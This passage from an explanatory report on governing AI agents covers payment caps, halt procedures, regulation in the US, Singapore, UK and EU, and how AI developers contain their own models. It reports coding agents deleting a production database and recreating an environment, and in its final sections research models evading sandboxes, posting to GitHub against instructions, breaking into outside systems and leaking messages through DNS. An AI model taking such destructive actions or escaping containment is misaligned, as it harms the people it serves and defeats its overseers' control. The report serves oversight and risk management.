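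On 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*), a similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

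TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data and let a single request erase both without confirmation. Access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach the live environment from the test one. Someone should have been responsible for checking that the backups would survive a mistake in the live system. No human could have halted the agent in nine seconds, so only a limit set beforehand or a way to undo the deletion would have helped. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

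The cause of an outage at Amazon is in dispute. According to a February 2026 Financial Times report, summarised by GeekWire and based on four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent change a system in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region and that the cause was a misconfigured role, which it called user error, not AI. A spokesperson said in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

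Both accounts can be true. The agent may have chosen a destructive step, and its role may have allowed it to take that step. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage. The missing duty was a review of access to live systems, which Amazon now requires a colleague to carry out.

### What each minute costs

The most that a faulty agent can pay out before someone stops it is:

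exposure = actions per hour × limit per action × hours until the halt

The invoice agent makes up to 250 payments an hour of up to 5,000 euros each, so if stopping it takes 30 minutes, it could pay out up to 625,000 euros in that time. This estimate uses the maximum payment because a fraudster who had misled the agent would seek larger payments than the average of 800 euros, at which the total would be 100,000 euros.

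The figure of 250 describes the normal workload, and it limits the agent only if software enforces it. Knight's router far exceeded its normal workload because it kept filling the same orders. If the manufacturer's payment tool accepted one payment a second, the agent could send 9 million euros in half an hour. The tool should therefore refuse payments above a set rate.

Because the daily cap of 1.8 million euros takes effect late, the manufacturer could add an hourly cap of 250,000 euros, a quarter more than the total of 250 average payments. The table assumes that the fault starts at the beginning of the day and that every payment is for the full 5,000 euros.

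| Time until the halt | No caps | Daily cap only | Daily and hourly caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 104,000 | 104,000 | 104,000 |
| 30 minutes | 625,000 | 625,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 hours | 2,500,000 | 1,800,000 | 500,000 |
| 8 hours | 10,000,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,800,000 |

The hourly cap should cover any 60-minute period. If it reset at ten o'clock, an agent that went wrong at 9:45 could pay out 250,000 euros before ten and another 250,000 by 10:15.

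Clerks can still cancel payments that are waiting for the 5 p.m. release, so the loss may be much smaller than the exposure. But the halt must freeze the payment queue as well as the agent, or the bad payments will go out at five.

### Rules for trading algorithms

Financial regulators have required controls of this kind for more than a decade. The US market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. A broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

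The European Union's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires a trading firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders. The firm's monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must watch trading in real time, and compliance staff must be able to use the kill functionality or reach someone who can.

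Most of this suits the invoice agent. The limit on repeated executions would have been particularly useful at Knight, and it would also catch an agent that kept paying the same bill. Orders and payments are easy to limit because they have prices and amounts, but if the agent leaked suppliers' prices by email, the exposure formula would give no figure in euros. The company could still cap how many messages the agent sends to outside addresses each hour.

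A rule doesn't guarantee a working control either. The market access rule already applied to Knight, whose chief executive had signed a certification in March 2012. Its compliance department had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

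### Singapore's checkpoint for financial agents

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial and technology companies published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), that proposes a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and the action that follows. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four parts. The first verifies that the request comes from a registered agent, and the second holds the institution's rules. The third compares the proposed action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes. The fourth records the decision in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

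| Outcome | What happens | A possible case for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | 800 euros to a known supplier, with a matching order |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | 4,900 euros to a known supplier that usually bills 500 |
| Escalate | A person decides | 7,000 euros to a known supplier |
| Deny | The action does not happen | A change to a supplier's bank details |

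*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors the white paper uses to choose between these outcomes: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The white paper criticises how companies now refer cases to people, often through "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag" with no deadline and no audit record, as with Knight's 97 emails.

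According to Fintech News Singapore, an institution can install the checkpoint by having the agent record each action it proposes, or by having a gateway intercept the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway seems safer, because an attacker who has misled the agent may also be able to falsify its records. Boksic says the white paper acknowledges this danger, though Boksic's employer sells software that keeps an independent record of agents' requests. A gateway does not help if the agent can bypass it, for example with a spare access token.

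Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not indicate what future guidance will require. According to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that companies have applied it to payments, wealth management and client work. These uses show that companies can build such checkpoints, but whether they prevent losses will depend on the rules they enforce. Many of Knight's 4 million trades would probably have passed individual checks, so the rules also need to cover totals and repetition.

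### Logs and alerts

During an incident, a clerk needs to find out within minutes which agent made a payment, who owns that agent and what else it has done since. A useful log entry for the invoice agent would give the time, the agent's identity and owner, the invoice and order numbers, the amount, the account paid, the rule that allowed the payment, and the versions of the model and instructions. The payment tool should write the entry, because a faulty agent may misreport its own actions.

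The company also has to decide what the agent may do if the log fails. The *Fail-closed behavior guide* documents a small open-source gateway that, when it cannot record events, refuses high-risk actions and any action that changes data, but still allows low-risk reading. The invoice agent could follow the same rule and keep matching invoices to orders without paying any. It could also do this while it waits for an approval. A draft internet standard by Sato covers what an agent may read during that wait, how long it waits and what happens if it cannot reach anyone.

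One of the simplest and most useful alerts compares an agent's outputs with its inputs. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The manufacturer could compare payments with invoices. If 250 invoices arrive in an hour and the agent makes 300 payments, something is probably wrong. The alert works even if nobody anticipated the cause.

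Adding more alerts can make monitoring worse. Suppose software checks ten warning signs every five minutes, which is 960 checks in an eight-hour day. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the staff will get about ten false alarms a day and may soon ignore every alert. The company should therefore let only the clearest signs, such as more payments than invoices, halt the agent automatically. Weaker signs can go to a named person, and if she has not responded in ten minutes, the agent stops paying until she does.

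### What a halt has to do

Switching off the model is only part of a halt. At the manufacturer, a full halt would have five steps:

1. The payment tool refuses new payments and freezes the queue.
2. The security team withdraws the agent's credentials, along with those of any agents it has started.
3. Engineers copy the logs, instructions and memory before anyone changes them.
4. Clerks take over the urgent invoices.
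5. The accounts team compares the ledger with the bank's records and reverses what it can.

The payment tool comes first because withdrawing credentials can take time to work. Some systems issue an access token that lasts an hour and don't check the agent's access again until it expires. An agent that kept such a token for the full hour could pay out another 1.25 million euros if nothing else blocked the payments.

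Credentials are also easier to withdraw if the agent has its own. If the invoice agent used the finance director's password, the security team could not lock it out without locking her out too. In November 2026, the head of MAS warned consumers not to give AI agents the login details for their financial accounts, because safeguards are still too weak (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*).

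How well manual processing works as a fallback depends on how long the halt lasts. With the five clerks processing 240 invoices a day, 5,280 would be waiting after three days. That backlog may be tolerable if most suppliers allow 30 days for payment and the clerks start with the bills due first. The company should work out in advance how long a halt it can tolerate, because people who fear a backlog will hesitate to stop the agent.

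To reverse an agent's actions, staff need to know when the fault began, which may be well before the first alert. If someone changed the agent's instructions at 9 a.m. and an alert sounded at 11, the accounts team would have to check about 500 payments. Stopping the agent can also leave a task half done. If the agent had sent a payment but not yet entered it in the ledger, it might pay the bill again after restarting.

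### Who may stop it, and who may restart it

Any accounts clerk, the engineer on call, the security team and the risk function should all be able to halt the agent without the finance director's consent. She may be on a flight, and because her department benefits from the agent's savings, she has a reason to wait for more evidence.

A needless halt usually costs much less than a late one. Suppose a needless halt costs 2,000 euros in overtime and late fees, while a real fault would cost 100,000 euros in the half hour it takes to investigate. Halting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2%. A clerk who thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault should therefore stop the agent before investigating.

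If many people can stop the agent, a nervous clerk might do so every week, and an outsider could send strange invoices to provoke a shutdown. The company can limit the disruption with partial halts, such as suspending payments to one supplier or cutting the limit to 500 euros. It should review needless halts to improve the alerts, but not punish the people who called them, or the next clerk will wait too long to stop the agent.

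Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. The finance director should decide, but only after the validator has confirmed that the fix works and the accounts team has reconciled the payments. The engineer who wrote the fix should not confirm it. The check might take ten minutes after a false alarm. After a real fault, the agent should restart with lower limits, as it had when it was first released.

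Rehearsals show whether these controls work. The risk function could plant a fault in the test copy without warning and measure how long the clerks take to stop it. If the software takes four minutes to raise an alert, a clerk takes nine to read it, finding someone with authority takes 12 and the halt takes five, the total is 30 minutes. Letting the clerk halt the agent without approval would cut the total to 18 minutes and the exposure from 625,000 to 375,000 euros. The company should also halt the real agent a few times a year, at a quiet hour, and ask the bank to confirm that no payment arrived afterwards. Some rehearsals should take place when the usual engineer is away.

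Rehearsing would also teach people to disconnect the system before trying to repair it. Knight's engineers tried the repair first, and it made the losses worse.

### Finding out what went wrong

Evidence can disappear quickly, because restarting an agent may erase its working memory and the vendor may replace the model. Before any repair, investigators need copies of the logs, the instructions, the documents the agent read, its permissions at the time and the record of who received each alert. They should treat the agent's own explanation only as a lead, even if it reads like the written confession that Crane got from the PocketOS agent.

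At the manufacturer, the chief risk officer should choose someone who neither built nor validated the agent to lead the incident review, because the validator may have missed the fault in testing. A serious incident may call for an outsider. Knight's settlement with the SEC required it to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, controls and incident response plans.

Investigators can also draw too narrow a lesson. In October 2011, ten months before its trading collapse, Knight ran a weekend test, left the test data in use on Monday morning, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

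In Amazon's retail business, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have, and that it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance. Correcting the wiki page would only prevent the same mistake from recurring. A thorough investigation would also establish which other outdated pages Amazon's tools rely on and why one engineer's error could spread so far.

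If the invoice agent pays 60 bills twice in 25 minutes because ledger searches are timing out, the investigators could pair each narrow fix with a broader one.

| Finding | Narrow fix | Broader fix |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a search that timed out as proof that nobody had paid the bill | Make the agent repeat the search | The payment tool refuses any payment until every required check has finished |
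| No alert sounded for 25 minutes | Add an alert for duplicate payments | Halt the agent whenever payments outnumber invoices |
| A clerk noticed but did not know she could halt the agent | Tell her | Include every clerk in the rehearsals |
| The tests covered a failed search but not a slow one | Add a test with a slow search | Test every tool with slow, missing and wrong results |

Each fix needs an owner and a deadline. The assumption that ledger searches finish in time belongs in the assumption register. Before the finance director restores the full payment limit, the validator should run the old version of the agent on the test copy with a slow ledger. If the old version does not pay any bills twice, the investigators have probably not found the real cause.

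## What do regulators and standards ask for?

Most of the manufacturer's controls are voluntary. It is not a bank, so bank supervisors' guidance does not apply, and the European Union's AI Act does not class paying suppliers as a high-risk use. Its auditors will still want to know how it controls payments, as they would if clerks made every payment. A bank that used a similar agent to decide on loans would face many more demands, which would vary by country.

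The texts also differ in how binding they are. A regulator can penalise a firm that breaks a binding rule. Supervisory guidance sets out what a regulator expects, and ignoring it may have consequences. A voluntary standard matters only to organisations that adopt it or whose customers insist on it.

| | United States: SR 26-2 | Singapore: central bank's AI guidelines | United Kingdom: Senior Managers Regime | European Union: AI Act |
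|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Supervisory, with no enforceable standard | Supervisory | Binding | Binding |
| Date of effect | 17 April 2026 | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 | 2016 for banks, 2019 for most other financial firms | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Does it cover agents? | No | Yes | Yes, as part of whatever the firm does | Yes, if the use is high-risk |
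| Who is accountable? | The bank | The institution, through its board and senior management | A named senior manager, as well as the firm | The provider for the design, the deployer for the use |
| Independent review | Effective challenge, for the models it covers | In proportion to risk | No specific rule | Providers usually assess their own systems |
| Testing | Usually before first use, then monitoring, for the models it covers | The draft asked for testing and monitoring | No specific rule | Before release, against measures set in advance |
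| Must a person be able to intervene? | Not addressed | The draft asked for human oversight | No specific rule | Yes |

### The American exclusion

The Federal Reserve and two other agencies state plainly that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance in SR 26-2. This follows a general policy on guidance that the agencies wrote into their rules in 2021. A supervisor therefore could not fault a bank merely for skipping a validation, but the agencies may still act if a bank breaks the law or controls its models so poorly that its practices become unsafe.

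A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance and adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover. So the agencies still expect banks to control their agents, but offer no advice on how to do it.

SR 26-2 can apply to only part of the process behind a single decision. Suppose a bank's agent collects a loan applicant's documents, uses a conventional statistical model to estimate the chance of default, and approves the loan. SR 26-2 covers the statistical model but not the agent that acts on its estimate. If the agent misreads a payslip and enters twice the applicant's real income, the bank will make a bad loan even though the model works as its validators found.

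The OCC, which supervises national banks, promised in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. The request would gather comments and would not by itself give banks new advice.

The exclusion can reasonably be defended as restraint. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a bank can validate a model by comparing its estimates with what happened. An agent that writes to a customer, moves money and changes a record produces no single estimate to compare. The 2011 guidance stayed in place for 15 years, so advice on agents written in early 2026 could have steered banks towards obsolete tests for nearly as long.

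But the exclusion also leaves the most autonomous systems with the least official guidance. A validator who wants another month to test an agent cannot cite a regulator's text that covers it. A manager in a hurry could describe a borderline system as agentic to avoid the bank's usual model review, although the footnote does not excuse the bank from reviewing the system in some form.

The legal gap is small, because SR 26-2 would not have been binding even if it had covered AI agents. Some binding rules also apply to an action regardless of the technology used. The market access rule that Knight Capital broke covers a broker's orders whether they come from a person, an old router or an AI agent. The main loss is that people inside banks who ask for caution have less leverage, which matters most where they were already easy to overrule.

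### Singapore puts agents inside the general rules

MAS, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, lists generative AI and AI agents among the technologies the guidelines cover. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and that MAS will consult the sector in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

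American regulators plan to ask a similar question. In the meantime, American banks have to work by analogy, while Singapore banks have general guidelines to apply to their agents.

The guidelines also carry more weight than SR 26-2. Breaking an MAS guideline is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, but how well an institution follows it can affect MAS's assessment of the institution's risk. A bank with a poor record could expect closer supervision.

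Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage them across the life cycle, address the risks of third-party AI, and apply these measures in proportion to their risk. Tan adds that the board and senior management should set how much risk the institution is willing to take (its risk appetite).

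The expectation for third-party AI may be the hardest to meet. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), an institution is accountable for AI in its services even when another company developed, operates or provides it. If an agent that a bank bought pays the wrong customer, the bank cannot simply pass the complaint to the vendor. It will need contractual rights to see logs and be told about model changes, which a small bank may struggle to get from a large AI company.

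MAS changed the timetable after consulting on a draft. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes a draft with a single 12-month transition period. Digital Policy Alert reports that in the final version, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and staff capability start a year later.

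That order makes sense, because a bank has to know which agents it has before it can decide how thoroughly to test each one. The draft asked institutions to keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use on three factors. *Fintech 2026* (Ang and Samynathan, 2026) lists these as impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance concerns how much people are involved, so an agent that pays refunds alone would rate higher than an assistant that uses the same model to draft replies. The drawback is that a bank could have a complete list of risky agents for a year before MAS expects the matching controls, although it could start with the riskiest ones sooner.

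The draft's life cycle controls included human oversight, evaluation and testing, monitoring and change management. IMDA's voluntary framework covers largely the same subjects for companies in general. According to the law firm Linklaters, in Conventus Law, the draft was less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but would probably still require major compliance work. In March 2026, MAS published a handbook with case studies, produced by a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms, to help institutions put AI risk management into practice.

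Singapore may tighten AI safeguards outside finance. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported on 6 October that the government was considering doing so as systems become more autonomous.

### A British manager's reasonable steps

The United Kingdom relies on a law that does not mention AI. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm allocates each important area of its business to a named senior manager. The regulator can fine or ban that manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the area at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

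In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, began a review of AI led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July, makes seven recommendations to the FCA's board, which create no duties for firms. One is that the FCA should monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks. Another is that it should use its own AI agents to supervise firms.

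The Mills Review leaves the basic law unchanged. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that the framework remains sound but is under strain, and that the difficulty is how to apply it as the human role changes and AI systems act more autonomously. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* confirms that there will be no special rulebook for AI. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, firms and other respondents did not want AI-specific rule changes either, but it remains unclear what "reasonable steps" requires of a senior manager.

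Suppose a British bank compensates customers whose complaints it upholds, and one senior manager is responsible for complaints. If staff decide each case, she can show that she hired competent people, trained them and had someone check their work.

If an agent then proposes each payment and staff approve it, the bank's records may look just as good, with a name beside every payment. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a list of approvals is weak evidence that anyone considered the cases. A manager who has read such findings and never measured her own reviewers would have trouble arguing that her steps were reasonable. She would have better evidence if she planted faulty proposals and counted how many her reviewers caught.

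Once the agent pays on its own and staff only observe, the important steps all come before the mistake. She could point to the payment limits, the test results, the alerts, the people who can halt the agent and the last rehearsal. Her signature on a general statement would add little. Knight Capital's chief executive signed one a few months before the router malfunctioned, attesting only that the firm had processes in place, not that its controls complied with the market access rule.

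This is an argument about what the duty ought to mean for agents, and the FCA may disagree. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI and to publish a guide to good and poor practice later in 2026. Managers would no doubt like a list of steps guaranteed to satisfy the duty, but the FCA has reason to be wary of providing one. Firms would do only what was listed, even after agents had changed enough to make the list inadequate.

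Reed and colleagues describe an incentive to monitor an agent very little and plead ignorance later. Personal liability weakens that incentive because a senior manager cannot plead ignorance as easily when failing to monitor the agent may itself be unreasonable. But liability could also make managers too cautious. They might keep people in jobs that an agent does better, because they would not be fined for keeping the old method.

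Liability for individuals also does little about failures that many firms share. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that the Review concluded supervision can't stay firm by firm when firms depend on the same AI. If 20 banks run agents on one model and an update makes all the agents misread a form, all 20 senior managers may have acted reasonably. Only a regulator with information from across the banks could spot the danger beforehand, and it would need to know which model each bank uses.

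### What the AI Act requires for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its use. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and choosing among job applicants. The list does not mention agents, so the same rule applies to them. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that pays invoices generally is not.

Two articles matter most for oversight. Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Depending on the circumstances, those people must be able to:

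- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures for high-risk systems to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. It does not require a person to approve every decision, so a well-designed agent could act alone between checks. It also sets no time limit for stopping a system, although the losses an agent causes depend largely on how quickly someone stops it.

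Article 26 covers the deployer, which uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. The fine for breaking these duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

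The Act treats a financial institution as meeting the monitoring duty if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law. The other duties still apply, so a bank that lets an agent assess borrowers would need a trained person with authority over the agent.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. The EU delayed the duties largely because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. Systems on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Agents change often, so a company that relies on this exemption might lose it when the vendor replaces the model.

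Deployers can also become providers by accident. If a company sets a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, it changes the agent's intended purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. These duties are much heavier than a deployer's and include technical documentation, risk management and an assessment of whether the system complies. At the manufacturer, someone in human resources could make this change with a few lines of instructions. That is a good reason for the agent register to record what each agent is for, as well as what it can access.

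The Act is more exact about testing than the financial texts. Providers must test a high-risk system before release, against measures and probability thresholds they have already defined, so they can't choose the pass mark after seeing the result. But providers set the thresholds themselves, so a provider could meet this requirement with a low threshold and still release a poor agent.

### A stop button is not a second opinion

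The AI Act sets strict requirements for intervention but looser ones for independent assessment. Providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed high-risk uses, and only some biometric systems may need an outside body to take part. SR 26-2, by contrast, covers validation and effective challenge at length but does not address stopping a system while it runs, as one would expect of guidance on models that produce estimates for people.

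A firm could therefore meet the European duties by giving an agent a trained supervisor and a stop button, even if only its developers had ever tested it. The supervisor would be the first independent person to see the agent's mistakes, and only after it had started work. Even then, the supervisor may be able to do little. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS backed checkpoints before each action because agents increasingly act at speeds beyond practical human oversight.

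Independent review is harder to write into law because regulators can more easily check whether a system has a stop button than whether a reviewer was rigorous. Legislators who want rules that inspectors can apply will tend to favour stop buttons, training records and logs.

An international bank could adopt the strictest requirement in each area. It would name one senior manager for each agent, as in London, and keep an inventory of agents with risk ratings, as in Singapore. Validators would test each agent and be as independent as American supervisors expect model reviewers to be. The people overseeing the agent would be able to stop it, as the AI Act requires. This approach would cost more than meeting each country's rules separately only for low-risk agents, because a high-risk agent, such as one that makes loan decisions, needs most of these measures anyway.

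Even that combination would include no measure of whether human oversight works. The Act requires human supervisors to be able to stay aware of automation bias, but none of the four regimes sets a minimum share of errors they must catch. A bank could comply with all four even if its reviewers missed four in five faulty decisions, as long as it had trained them and recorded what they did.

### Standards and what a certificate covers

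Standards bodies offer more detail than legislators, though nobody has to follow their standards unless a law or contract requires it. In the United States, NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before agents were common. Its AI centre, CAISI, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote agents that are secure and can work with one another. NIST has also been adapting its catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents, alongside its draft on agent identity. Because this work concentrates on security, it will help a company stop an impostor from using its agent, but it offers less help in checking whether an uncompromised agent reads invoices correctly.

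ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard on managing AI. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. An outside body can audit this management system and issue a certificate, which typically lasts three years with yearly checks.

The certificate covers how the organisation works, not any agent it uses. If the manufacturer applied for one, the auditor would ask whether it had assessed the invoice agent's risks, named an owner, set objectives and followed its own procedures, but would not run 6,000 invoices through the agent. A company could hold a certificate while its agent got one payment in 100 wrong, provided it had a process for finding and handling such errors.

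An organisation chooses which parts of its business an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers. A software vendor might certify the office that builds its chatbot and also sell an invoice agent built by another team, which the certificate would not cover. The standard also does not give companies a legal presumption that they comply with the EU AI Act. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for that purpose.

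A certificate is still useful because getting one forces a company to write down who is responsible for what, and an outsider checks at least once a year whether that record is true. Many small vendors would otherwise have less than this. A buyer should ask for the statement of scope, to check that it includes the product on sale, and for the agent's test results, which the certificate does not contain.

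## How do AI developers oversee their own systems?

The manufacturer can cap what its invoice agent pays, but it did not train the underlying model and cannot see how the developer trained it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models internally, often long before customers or outside testers can examine them. They also decide how tightly to restrict those models, and the restrictions slow the research they compete on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, and reports "great cost and delays" from tighter security. A developer that loosened these restrictions would benefit immediately, and outsiders might never find out.

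### Escapes during research

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company first gave to a limited group of staff. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the environment that limits what a program can reach, and submitted the results to a public project on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen and used the method.

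OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured such failures. It paused access, added software that monitors whole sessions, and replayed some of the incidents with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. It had no effect only because it timed out. A reviewer with no stake in restoring access might have rated the command's severity by what it would have done if it had finished.

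A more serious escape happened in July 2026. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, summarises OpenAI's account. During a cybersecurity test, a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release got past the controls separating it from the internet. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an internal service for fetching software to leave messages and reach the internet.

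OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

On 20 September, an agent doing a search task in training found another way to send messages out. It sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A DNS request has to carry some text, so a badly configured system can leak messages even when it blocks ordinary web traffic. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers.

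### Seconds to halt, hours to decide

OpenAI's monitoring software detected the September leak within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The job kept running for about two and a half more hours. Under a rule OpenAI had set in August, staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false. If the September alert fell under that rule, the response was about two hours late.

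OpenAI can now stop research jobs much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all research work in which models produce output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The block is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. The models also stop if Control Room itself fails. 日本時事新聞 attributes the 35 seconds to stored permissions that take time to expire, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

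However, being able to halt a job in 35 seconds helps little if people take hours to order the halt. OpenAI's more important change is probably that software now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, so the clearest cases no longer need a human decision. A person must still judge subtler misbehaviour, and may have to interrupt an expensive training run on incomplete evidence. A halt also cannot recall messages already sent outside the company.

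### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
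| Staff use | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | The model's alignment (its tendency to act as intended), filters and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, filters and investigations after the event |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies first on containment. It surrounds each job with a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network barrier, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. OpenAI removes most of this containment when it gives staff access to a model. Before doing so, it tests whether the model evades restrictions, and it replays records of employees' past coding sessions to see how the model behaves in them.

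Oversight within an AI developer depends largely on who can block a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025 and now being revised, assigns a group of the company's leaders to recommend safeguards. Senior management may reject their advice, and a safety committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group is therefore closer to a management committee than to the separate risk function that Schuett proposed for AI developers.

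In late September, OpenAI withheld a model that fell short in safety tests. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but argued that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process". The decision suggests that OpenAI's safety review has some influence over releases, though outsiders still cannot tell how many models passed that should have failed.

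### How to attack a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict.

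The manufacturer could write a small safety case for its payment cap. The main claim would be that the invoice agent cannot pay out more than 1.8 million euros in a day. This claim depends on three conditions: every payment goes through the payment tool, the tool adds correctly, and nobody can raise the cap alone. The company already tests the first two. Each condition needs its own evidence. The format lets a reviewer challenge the claims one at a time, and one false claim can invalidate the whole case.

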